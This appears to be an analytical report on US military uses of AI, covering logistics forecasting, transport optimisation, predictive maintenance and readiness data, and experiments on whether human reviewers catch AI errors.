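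Comparing the error rate of people using AI with that of the AI alone would show whether their checking helps. Suppose a tool writes 100 plans and 97 are valid. If reviewers fix two of the three bad plans but spoil five good ones, only 94 are valid after review. If only 70 of the tool's plans are valid, reviewers who fix 15 and spoil five raise the total to 80. Researchers have made this kind of comparison in experiments on AI advice, and the Air Force could do the same with its battle managers.

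First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. She was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more as she used them. Her account suggests that people can improve the plans, but the published scores don't show how often they did, or whether growing trust in the tools made planners less likely to notice a bad plan.

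Ohlund expects the human role to shrink. He told SIGNAL Media that with a human "on the loop", the computer will make, rank and sequence all the recommendations, and the person will "just make some final decisions". That person is still in the loop by the usual definition. A battle manager who only picks from a list may become worse at noticing that a weapon won't work in cloudy weather. The Air Force could check this by having experienced users of the tools plan without them once or twice a year and comparing their scores with their earlier ones.

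## Does AI improve supply and transport?

Software has cut some military logistics tasks from hours to seconds, and it can probably find cheaper flight schedules than people do by hand. There is much less evidence that it gets more parts, fuel and ammunition to the units that need them. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which provides most of the military's consumable supplies, reports fairly small gains in forecasting, most of them in simulations.

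Logistics staff use software to forecast what units will need, to spot suppliers who may deliver late or sell counterfeit parts, and to choose routes, loads and places to keep stock.

### Forecasting demand

The simplest forecast, called the "naive" forecast, repeats last year's demand. If units ordered 120 fuel filters last year, planners expect them to order 120 this year. This is a useful baseline because a more complicated method should beat it. According to *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026), an article on DLA's website, the naive forecast is 50 percent accurate and the agency's published forecast is three points worse. By one common formula, a forecast of 150 filters would be 50 percent accurate if units ordered 100.

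DLA's current methods each use a single variable, such as past orders. They work adequately for about 60 percent of items, but DLA ends up with too much of another 20 percent and too little of the rest. Demand for many items is very hard to forecast, because 80 percent of the five million items DLA manages average no orders in a year. Suppose units order a certain helicopter bracket once every five years. A forecast of zero is right four years out of five, but in the fifth year a helicopter has to wait for the part. The wait could be long, because vendors take more than six months to deliver most stocked items.

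Machine learning can use many variables at once. A model trained on past orders, maintenance schedules and deployments might learn that a brigade orders more filters two months before it leaves. For fuel and ammunition, the useful variables include planned flying hours and the expected length of the fighting. Harper reported that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department had underestimated how long wars would last. A model trained mainly on peacetime orders could make the same mistake.

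Bella describes three DLA projects:

| Project | Reported gain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that combine several algorithms | Accuracy up 3.5%, over-forecasts down by $102 million, for 50,000 items | Simulation from a 2019 project | In development again since July 2025 |
| Army usage data for parts of the Bradley fighting vehicle | Accuracy up 8% for fast-moving items, no gain for almost 80% of items | Simulation | In the demand plan for some items since July 2025 |
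| Predicted delivery times | Average error down by 32 days | Estimate | In use since March 2025 |

A 3.5 percent gain would raise the accuracy of the current published forecast to about 49 percent, or to 50.5 percent if Bella means percentage points. The naive forecast is already about that accurate, so DLA should test the new model against it too. The $102 million is the value of the forecasting error, not money saved. DLA saves money only if the new model leads it to buy less, and a model can reduce over-forecasts by predicting lower demand for everything, which would cause more shortages.

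The Bradley project addresses the bullwhip effect, in which steady use looks erratic to a distant supplier. If Army units use ten parts a week but the Army orders 130 every quarter, DLA receives no orders for months and then a large one. With the weekly figures, it can plan for ten a week and hold less stock.

The third project uses a random forest trained on ten years of purchases. A random forest averages the estimates of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. If units use ten filters a week and the delivery comes 32 days later than planned, DLA will be about 46 filters short, so better delivery estimates could prevent shortages. Bella writes that analytics also reduced stock-outs and customers' waiting times, but gives no figures.

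### When planners overrule the model

DLA's planners changed 165,000 delivery times on the model's advice, but they made exceptions where colleagues did not trust it. Bella recalls "countless late night phone calls" to win people over. He does not report how many exceptions there were or whether the planners' estimates were more accurate than the model's. Many of those orders should have arrived by now, so DLA could compare both estimates with the actual delivery dates.

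The closest thing to a measurement comes from DLA, which has found that forecasts from its customers, the military services, improve only 25 percent of its own statistical forecasts. The other 75 percent did not necessarily get worse, since some of the input may have made no difference. Still, the result suggests that people often add little when they adjust a forecast. They should do better when they know something the data don't contain, such as a recent factory fire or an unannounced exercise.

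### Screening suppliers

A screening model gives each supplier a risk score. Signs of trouble might include late deliveries, falling income, a price far below normal, or an address that a banned company once used. The score can't prove that a part is counterfeit, so someone still has to check the paperwork or test the part. Adarryl Roberts, DLA's chief information officer, wrote in a white paper that AI could also recommend other approved suppliers during a disruption (summarised in Reece, 2025, *DLA applying AI to supply chain risk management, warfighter readiness*).

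DLA's models identified 19,000 of 43,000 suppliers (44 percent) as high-risk, according to Trax, a company that sells supply chain software. A list that long gives staff little help in choosing whom to investigate unless the models also rank the suppliers. If 2,000 of the 43,000 were really unreliable or fraudulent and the models caught every one, only about 11 percent of the flagged suppliers would be unreliable or fraudulent. An honest company can lose orders because of a false alert, and the military has few suppliers to spare. Bella notes that the number of small businesses in the defence industry fell by 40 percent in a decade.

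Recall, the share of counterfeit parts that the model catches, is even harder to measure. If nobody noticed that a part was counterfeit, the training data list it as genuine, and the model may learn to classify similar parts as genuine too.

DLA also uses AI for more than screening and forecasting. *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* (Reece, 2025) reports that the agency had more than 55 models in production, testing or use by March 2025. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that it also had nearly 200 bots running autonomously by September 2026. These "agentic" bots can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. When a bot drafts an order, a human is in the loop only if a buyer has to approve the order before it is placed.

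### Choosing routes and loads

Transport planning is largely optimisation, which means searching for the best plan within certain limits. Suppose six loads weigh 8, 7, 6, 5, 5 and 5 tonnes, and each aircraft can carry 18 tonnes. If the crew works from the heaviest load to the lightest and puts each one on the first aircraft with room, the first aircraft gets 8 and 7, the second gets 6, 5 and 5, and the last 5 tonnes need a third. But two aircraft are enough if one takes 8, 5 and 5 and the other takes 7, 6 and 5.

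There are 64 ways to divide six loads between two aircraft, but about a trillion ways to divide 40. A real schedule also has to allow for crew rest, runway lengths and deadlines. Optimisation software uses mathematical rules to discard large groups of plans without checking each one. The same method can choose which depots should hold which parts so that most units can get them within, say, two days.

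People give the software the limits and the goal, so none of this requires machine learning. Machine learning can supply some of the numbers, such as how long unloading will take at a crowded airfield. An LLM can translate a planner's request into limits the software can use, or explain the finished schedule. The planner still has to choose the goal, because the cheapest schedule might deliver the ammunition last.

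The best-known recent figures come from the Defense Innovation Unit's *Air Logistics Optimization Prototyped for DoD Leveraging Enterprise Commercial Solutions* (2025), which describes tools meant to replace scheduling by hand. Amazon demonstrated one for Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo around the world. Its routes cut the cost of operating missions by 12 percent and the cost of delivering pallets by 10 percent. They also used up to 50 percent fewer aircraft, the best result among several options. Costs may have fallen much less than the number of aircraft because fewer aircraft flying more trips can burn nearly as much fuel.

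These savings come from a demonstration, and the article does not say which flights the demonstration covered. Amazon planned to continue the trial through September 2025. Google's tool for the Navy was closer to regular use, and the Defense Innovation Unit expected it to cut scheduling time from weeks to hours.

Even good planning software needs correct limits, such as how much each aircraft can carry. Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport aircraft, lacks the data tools to work out how operating conditions affect payloads, according to research summarised in Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning*. Aircraft can carry less in hot weather, for example, so a plan that assumes full loads may fail in a Gulf summer.

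### DART and the Gulf crisis

The military used this kind of planning software long before LLMs. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, planners used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to schedule the movement of troops and supplies to Saudi Arabia. Developers had built the prototype in eight weeks.

People often say that DART alone repaid 30 years of spending on AI research. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) traces this claim to a US Commerce Department report from August 1994. In Tate's version, DART repaid everything the US government had invested in AI research. Other versions count only the money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

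Tate does not say how much DART saved or how much the government had spent. He was also introducing papers from the research programme that produced DART, so he had a reason to repeat favourable claims about it. To check the claim, we would need an estimate of what the same movement would have cost with older tools. DART may well have saved a lot of money, but Tate's statement is not enough evidence to conclude that it repaid three decades of research.

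### Logistics inside Maven

During the war with Iran, Transcom put data scientists on its operations floor for the first time. They built about 33 apps in the Maven Smart System in two weeks, and some were still in use in November, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). One app read incoming State Department cables and summarised those about issues such as access to bases and airspace. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the last day's movements and delays for Transcom's commander, a task that used to take four or five people hours.

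Both apps probably use LLMs, and the daily summary clearly saves labour. The number of late flights should come from a database search, though, because an LLM may miscount when counting from text. The cable app could cause more serious trouble. If it leaves out a cable in which a country withdraws permission to fly over its territory, planners may send aircraft on a route they can't use.

We cannot tell from these time savings whether cargo arrived sooner. General Randall Reed, Transcom's commander, said in April that "smart" systems had helped his staff develop options faster. The command also rerouted aircraft through other airfields and spread out its fuel stocks, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). Reed gave no delivery times, and staff could have made many of these changes without AI.

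Other parts of the military also use MSS for supplies. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, it helped responders decide how many truckloads of water to send to each area (Wentling, 2024, *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief*). The Army has since given a contract to Gallatin AI, whose planning tool, Navigator, already runs inside MSS. Navigator is designed to combine the Army's records of stock, personnel and equipment (Defence Blog, *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software*). The Marines are still testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of war (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*).

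### When the records are wrong

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a unit will need 10 pumps. The database lists 40 in the depot, but there are only 4. The model orders none, and the unit ends up 6 pumps short even though the forecast was correct.

In September 2026, Stanley told a conference that the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but "not good at" linking its supply data from end to end. Harper reports that Stanley wanted to connect logistics records with procurement, and even with goods the government does not own yet, to prepare for wars lasting 90 to 180 days. Stanley usually promotes the Pentagon's AI, which makes his admission especially believable.

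Bella describes the same problem at DLA, which cannot see much of what its customers have in stock or how quickly they use it. He estimates that planning stock across the whole supply chain could reduce DLA's inventory by almost $6 billion. That figure assumes a 35 percent cut, which is among the best results from private business. Businesses that know when their next delivery will come can safely hold less stock than the military, which needs extra in case a delivery never arrives.

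RAND advised against letting AI distribute the Air Force's spare parts because records were scattered. The Government Accountability Office found restrictive data rules in command systems, and such rules could also keep supply records separate.

Roberts argues that DLA should not wait for perfect data, because its staff already make decisions with imperfect data (Department of War). He is right that waiting has drawbacks, since DLA has to order parts either way. But a better model will not correct a wrong stock count, so DLA also needs people to count what is on the shelves. The agency plans a shared digital system with an AI-assisted view of its supply networks (Jamison, 2026, *DLA Releases FY 2027 Guidance Focused on Digital Backbone, Supply Chain Modernization*). This system would make wrong counts easier to find only if someone checks the records that go into it.

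### Why the best route can be dangerous

Regular deliveries save money but also show an enemy where to attack. *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Reed called this a "self-induced vulnerability" in a September 2026 speech. He wants AI to help randomise routes and predict what units will need, but he did not describe a finished system.

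Suppose three roads lead to a base, and the trip takes four, five or six hours depending on the road. Software that minimises travel time will always choose the four-hour road, so an enemy will know where to wait. If the software picks a road at random each time, an ambush on one road will meet only a third of the convoys, but the average trip will take five hours, or 25 percent longer. Planners have to tell the software how much extra time and fuel they will accept for safety. Savings from a peacetime flight schedule may not carry over to a war, because wartime flights also need to be hard to predict.

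An enemy could also tamper with the data. Reed warned that manipulated algorithms could lead staff into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". False fuel orders from one base, for example, could draw trucks away from another. A planner could detect false orders by phoning the base, but with thousands of orders a day, staff can only phone about the largest or strangest ones.

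## Does predictive maintenance raise readiness?

Predictive maintenance has probably prevented some accidents and breakdowns, but there is little evidence that it keeps more aircraft ready to fly. The services mostly report individual successes. The share of Air Force aircraft fit for a mission has fallen, although old aircraft and parts shortages could explain the decline.

### How software predicts a failure

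The military can replace a part after it breaks, on a fixed schedule, or when data suggest that it will soon fail. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit of predictive maintenance, gives the example of a tyre, which may burst at speed, damage the suspension and injure people if the crew waits for it to fail. Replacing it every 30,000 miles or three years may waste a good tyre. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and the history of similar tyres to choose a better time to replace it.

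Suppose a helicopter gearbox has sensors for vibration and oil temperature. Engineers collect readings from many gearboxes, along with repair records that show when each one failed. They use this data to train a model that estimates, from a gearbox's readings, the chance that it will fail within the next 50 flight hours. When the estimate passes a threshold the engineers have chosen, such as 20 percent, the software sends an alert. A maintainer then inspects the gearbox and decides whether to replace it.

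The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which manages the service's equipment programmes, describes two methods of predictive maintenance. Failure-history models learn from records of a component's past failures, so they can work on old aircraft with few sensors. They may show that pumps of a certain age often fail, but not that one particular pump is running hot. Sensor-based models monitor individual parts for signs of deterioration. GAO notes that predictive maintenance doesn't always need AI. A simple rule, such as an alert at a certain oil temperature, may be enough.

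Acting on correct predictions can distort the data used to retrain a model. If maintainers replace every strongly vibrating gearbox before it fails, the records will contain few failures after strong vibration, and a retrained model may learn that vibration is harmless. Engineers can avoid this by taking the removed gearboxes apart and recording which ones were damaged.

### How many false alarms are too many?

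Suppose 20 of 1,000 parts will fail this year, and each failure grounds an aircraft for five days. A planned replacement grounds it for only one day, because the crew can have the part and tools ready.

| Approach | Failures | Planned replacements | Days out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for failures | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Model with 30 false alarms | 6 | 44 | 74 |
| Model with 80 false alarms | 6 | 94 | 124 |
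| Replace every part on schedule | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both models catch 14 of the 20 failures, a recall of 70 percent. The one with 30 false alarms saves 26 days compared with having no model, while the one with 80 loses 24. A model breaks even at 56 false alarms, when 14 of its 70 alerts, or 20 percent, are correct. The threshold is 20 percent because a planned replacement takes a fifth as long as fixing a failure. If a failure took 20 days to fix instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 5 percent.

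A quick inspection can also make a poor model useful. If maintainers can recognise every false alarm in a quarter of a day, the military loses about 68 days with the model that gives 80 false alarms, even fewer than with the other model without inspections. Because a failed gearbox can kill a crew, it may also be worth accepting many false alarms to catch one more failure, even if more days are lost.

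### PANDA and the Air Force

The Air Force began working on predictive maintenance in 2016. Its main platform is PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, which the software company C3 AI has helped develop since 2020. The programme uses maintenance history, onboard sensors and telemetry, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

In 2023 the Air Force made PANDA its system of record, or official data source, for predictive maintenance. The platform then covered 16 aircraft types and routinely produced more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. It is unclear over what period, or how many were correct. That November, a team finished a project on improving the use of PANDA, which suggests that units were using it less than the Air Force wanted.

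The Air Force has since raised the ceiling on C3 AI's contract to $450 million, and work can continue until October 2029, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Air Force $450M AI Contract*. The article says the platform could improve aircraft availability by "up to 25%", but even a tiny improvement would fit that claim.

By the summer of 2026, most of the Air Force's AI projects for maintenance and supply were still experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Predictive software already helped maintain engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport plane, and the F100 fighter engine was next. An official quoted in McDonald's *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* (2026) said the tools are typically for engines like those in commercial use, where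 companies had already tried them.

The Air Force was also testing tools to identify which F-16 parts are most likely to ground the jet, and it planned to add AI maintenance tools to the B-52 bomber within a year. This slow progress is consistent with PANDA covering 16 aircraft types, because GAO found that the Air Force had started with a small number of components on each aircraft. A covered aircraft can still have many parts that PANDA doesn't monitor.

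### The other services

The Army, Navy and Marine Corps have their own programmes, which GAO described in 2022 and has followed since.

| Service | Main equipment and dates | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Apache helicopters from 2005; all Apaches and Black Hawks and at least 65% of Chinooks by 2022; trials on wheeled vehicles from 2012 | First formal programmes expected in fiscal year 2027 |
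| Navy | H-1 helicopters from fiscal 2016; F/A-18 jets from 2019; the destroyer USS Mason from 2020 and two more in 2022 | Annual reporting of results since 2025 |
| Marine Corps | Aircraft shared with the Navy's programme; 20 trucks from 2020, with up to 300 planned for fiscal 2022 | Trials, with no complete plan as of January 2026 |

Installing sensors is easier than acting on their readings. In 2022 the Army, Navy and Marine Corps did not regularly use predictions to replace parts or postpone scheduled work on any of their aircraft, even though some Apaches had carried sensors for 17 years.

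Moving the data is also difficult. The Navy increased some sensor readings from once an hour to once a second, but ships have limited bandwidth for sending them to analysts on shore. The Army didn't have enough portable computers to collect data from its vehicles and aircraft.

### The 2022 audit and its follow-up

The Pentagon first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. GAO's audit 20 years later found that they had made little progress until recently. One reason was that no service had put a single office in charge with enough authority, staff and money. The Air Force office leading the work could buy some equipment for predictive maintenance, but it couldn't increase the supply of spare parts.

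GAO also found that the services generally had no specific way to measure whether the predictions helped. Army officials were confident that they did, but said they lacked the data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

According to GAO, the services had carried out nine of its 16 recommendations by January 2026. Every service now has an organisation in charge of predictive maintenance, and all except the Marine Corps have an implementation plan. Six of the seven open recommendations are for the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force to set measurable goals and monitor results. The Air Force had expected to finish its measures by December 2025 but had sent GAO no update by January. The Army expected to develop its measures in 2027.

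Only the Navy has carried out all the recommendations about its measures. One of its early goals was to cut repairs after failure from 40 percent of F/A-18 maintenance in fiscal 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. This is a poor measure by itself. If crews spend 40 out of 100 maintenance hours on repairs after failure, adding 100 hours of useless predictive work lowers the share to 20 percent without preventing a single failure. The Navy's later plans also track unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, which are much harder to improve with useless work.

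### Claims of avoided failures

Some individual successes are convincing. Sensors on an Apache detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Army credits predictive maintenance with avoiding four serious accidents in all. The Navy and Marine Corps estimate that replacing faulty H-1 parts early, including cracked bearings, avoided 29 emergency landings. A mechanic can see a crack in a bearing, so it is good evidence that the prediction was right.

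Claims about savings are harder to check. The Army told GAO that it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawks over six years and freed 5,324 maintenance hours. That is about $40,000 per hour, so nearly all of the savings must come from something other than labour, such as part failures or accidents the Army believes it prevented. The total then depends on how many of those parts would have failed and how much those failures would have cost.

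The Navy's largest reported improvement is in "physiological episodes", in which a pilot performs worse because of problems such as low oxygen or cabin pressure. These rose from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in fiscal 2017 across several types of aircraft. The Navy introduced a predictive tool in 2019 and reported that episodes fell by about 80 percent. The drop is encouraging, but the tool may not account for all of it if the Navy changed equipment or training in the same period.

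Other gains were small. The Air Force says it avoided 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance on eight C-5 cargo aircraft in just under two years, or less than 11 hours per aircraft. Even if every hour of work had kept a plane on the ground for a full day, each aircraft would have gained only about 11 days in two years.

### Readiness has fallen

The usual measure of readiness is the mission capable rate, the share of time that an aircraft can fly and perform at least one of its missions. The Air Force's overall rate fell from nearly 78 percent in 2012 to 62 percent in fiscal 2024, according to Air Force Times (2025). At that rate, about 1,900 aircraft were out of action on an average day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years* gives 67 percent for 2024, down from 71 percent in 2022. Its 2024 figure is higher because it averages the rates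 for each aircraft type without weighting them by fleet size.

The Air Force has not published a full set of rates since then, but some figures have come out in hearings and audits. Several of the aircraft with early predictive maintenance programmes have done badly.

| Aircraft | Predictive maintenance | Mission capable rate |
|---|---|---|
| C-5 cargo plane | 84 hours of work avoided on eight aircraft | 49% in fiscal 2024, 37% in April 2026 |
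| B-1 bomber | $5 million saved on ten aircraft in two years | 55% in fiscal 2022, 47% in fiscal 2023 |
| KC-135 tanker | Some parts from 2019, an "All-in" effort from 2021 | Below standard every year from 2019 to 2025 |
| Army CH-47F Chinook | $24 million in costs avoided on Chinooks | Below goal every year from 2015 to 2024 |

The C-5 figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Parts Key to Bringing Up C-5’s Low Readiness Rate*, and the B-1 figures come from the magazine's earlier list of rates. The Pentagon withheld the tankers' exact rates from GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026). The Chinook result comes from *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate.

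These numbers show that predictive maintenance has not solved the readiness problem, but it may have kept the rates from falling even further.

The average age of Air Force aircraft rose from about 17 years in 1994 to nearly 32 in 2024. Over the same period, availability, which also counts aircraft waiting for major repairs, fell from 73 to 54 percent. Parts are also short, and Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force has a $14 billion supply hole, service officials say*, reports a large funding gap for supplies. KC-135 tankers lacked two kinds of avionics component that they need for the Air Force to consider them mission capable.

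The mix of aircraft can also affect the rate. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* projects that fighters will become less available, even though they will be younger on average, because more of them will be F-35s, which are difficult to maintain. The F-35's mission capable rate fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Janes.

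A rise in an aircraft's mission-capable rate would not prove that predictive maintenance works. The F-15C's rate rose from 33 to 53 percent in a year as the Air Force retired its oldest and worst-performing jets. A prediction tool introduced that year might have gotten credit for the increase.

The overall mission capable rate is also too crude to show the effect of one model. If the 1,000 parts in the earlier example were on 100 aircraft, the better model would save 26 of the 36,500 aircraft-days in a year, raising the rate by only 0.07 percentage points. The Air Force would need good models for many parts before their combined effect showed up clearly in the rate.

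### A fair comparison

The Air Force could measure the effect by comparing similar squadrons with and without alerts. Suppose 20 squadrons fly the same type of aircraft, and a lottery decides which ten receive alerts. Over the next year, the mission capable rate falls from 60 to 55 percent in those ten and from 60 to 50 percent in the others. The alerts would then have raised readiness by about five percentage points, even though the rate fell in both groups.

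The lottery matters because units that are keen on predictive maintenance may maintain their aircraft better even without it. The Air Force chose the B-1 and KC-135 for more predictive maintenance partly because officers or offices responsible for them had asked for it. Both groups in a trial would also need equal access to spare parts. Otherwise, the squadrons with alerts could improve their rates by ordering parts early and leaving fewer for the others.

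The squadrons without alerts could still run the model in the background. Engineers would then see which flagged parts failed and how many failures the model missed, and could calculate its precision and recall. They should do this only with parts whose failure is not dangerous, because someone has to see an alert about a part like an Apache gearbox.

### Why maintainers ignore alerts

During the Navy's first trial on the USS Mason, the crew didn't act on the predictions. Some of the algorithms were wrong, so the crew had good reason to doubt the alerts. For a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the alerts. Both changes may have helped, but the Navy made them together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

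Predictive maintenance creates work for crews even when an alert is correct. Maintainers told GAO that recording it separately took time away from more urgent repairs. Overworked crews are reluctant to replace a part that still works when another aircraft is broken. Many maintainers are also inexperienced. Officials at one tanker base told GAO that they had their full number of maintainers, but that about 75 percent lacked the necessary experience. Those maintainers may find it harder to judge whether an alert is right.

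Maintainers can't act on some alerts because they lack spare parts. When GAO visited, the Air Force had no extra spare parts for predictive maintenance on the KC-135, and shortages also limited it on the B-1. Predictions can make a shortage worse at first. In the earlier example, maintainers using the better model need 50 parts instead of 20, although the depot can test the 30 good parts they removed and return them to stock. If no replacement is in stock, removing a suspect part that isn't dangerous grounds an aircraft that could still fly. *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the new campaign aims to deliver parts sooner and speed up engineering support and major repairs for both bombers.

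Maintainers may also worry about their jobs, because the services partly base staffing on maintenance hours and a unit that saves time could eventually lose people. Temporary exemptions let units use the saved hours to catch up on other work, which gives them a better reason to cooperate.

Each alert could also show how often earlier alerts for the same part were correct. One airline told GAO that more than 95 percent of its alerts were valid, and seeing that figure would give a maintainer a strong reason to act. If only three in 20 had been correct, as in the example with 80 false alarms, the maintainer should inspect the part before replacing it.

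## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

People catch some of the machine's mistakes, but often fewer than they would if they judged each case without seeing the machine's answer. They do best when they are good at the task and can check the answer against evidence. Experiments with soldiers and cadets have found less blind trust than many critics of military AI expect, but those experiments took place in classrooms and on screens, not in a working targeting cell.

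### Two ways to score a team

Researchers call it augmentation when a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. They call it synergy when the pair also does better than the AI alone, which is harder to achieve. In the earlier example, the analysts scored 80 alone, the software scored 90 alone, and the team scored 86, so the team achieved augmentation but not synergy.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied both tests to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To measure synergy, they took the team's average score in each experiment and subtracted the average score of the person or the AI alone, whichever was higher. The experiments used different scales, so they divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The average result was −0.23. If the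 standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the team would score about 2 points worse than the better of the two working alone. On the easier test, the average result was +0.64, or about 6 points better than people alone.

The averages hide a large split. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Two of the tasks show the difference clearly, because the researchers used the same screen design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for both:

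| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones is unlikely to notice when the AI gets one wrong.

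If the same pattern holds in the military, review should help more where people outperform the software. Analysts did better than Maven in the 2024 comparison, so they should be able to correct many of its labels. In the Air Force's planning experiments, the best software did far better than the planners, so planners who overruled it might make the plans worse. A detector that improves every year could also become more accurate than its reviewers without anyone noticing.

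In more than 95 percent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also how the military says it uses most of its AI. The method makes teams look slightly worse than they are. In a small experiment, the higher of two scores is partly luck, so the "better partner" seems better than it is. This could account for some of the −0.23, but probably not for a loss as large as 0.54.

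*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes LLMs, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. They did worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35, but only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. Results were better on both tests when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In targeting, for example, software could measure the distance from a launcher to a clinic while an analyst finds out whether the clinic is open. The studies also differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the better results.

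### One reviewer, two ways of working

The military can truthfully say that a person reviewed every label even if the reviewer missed most of the machine's errors. Suppose a machine labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 of them wrong. Suppose also that one reviewer judges every vehicle independently and catches 90 of the errors, while another sees the machine's label first and catches only 30. The first reviewer lets through 10 wrong labels, or 1 percent of the total, and the second lets through 70, or 7 percent.

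Reviewers also reject some correct labels. Suppose the independent reviewer rejects 5 percent of them and the reviewer who sees the machine's label first rejects 1 percent. Suppose also that a third reviewer, who distrusts the machine, accepts only 5 percent of its errors but rejects 15 percent of its correct labels.

| Reviewer | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels rejected | Total mistakes |
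|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Judges independently | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Sees the label first | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| Distrusts the machine | 5 | 135 | 140 |

The distrustful reviewer makes more mistakes than the machine would alone. That reviewer could still be the best person for the job if accepting a wrong label leads to an attack on a bus, while rejecting a label only means that a drone has to fly past again.

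The best way to review also changes as the machine improves. If the machine makes only 10 errors in 1,000 labels, the independent reviewer misses 1 of them but rejects about 50 correct labels. The same reviewer cut mistakes nearly in half when the machine made more errors, but now leaves about five times as many mistakes as the machine made alone.

### Experts follow wrong answers too

Experienced professionals have done almost as badly as people who accepted 70 percent of a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

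When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent. Very experienced radiologists did much better, falling from 82 to 46 percent, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI was fake and made errors unusually often, so the percentages may not apply to a real hospital.

A ranking can mislead experts as well. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a computer's list of possible matches with the most similar print at the top. The researchers secretly shuffled the lists, and the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. A targeting officer with a ranked list of targets or weapons could also spend more time on the first option.

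Studies of LLMs have found both benefits and the same kind of bias. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with their usual resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), however, they did not clearly beat the AI working alone. In another randomised trial, physicians who used an LLM showed automation bias when it was wrong (*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*).

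Researchers have studied intelligence analysts much less. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible use. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test in which expert reviewers accepted deliberately deceptive reports on cyber threats as genuine as often as they accepted authentic ones. The test had only ten reviewers, but the result is worrying for anyone who relies on analysts to notice a well-written false report.

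### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

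Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a suggestion. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people become overconfident about a technology when they know a little about it, then learn its limits as they find out more.

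This is a good reason not to rely on a one-hour introduction to AI. However, the top of the curve is based on only the 25 participants who answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer also isn't always a mistake, because the advice may be right half the time. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

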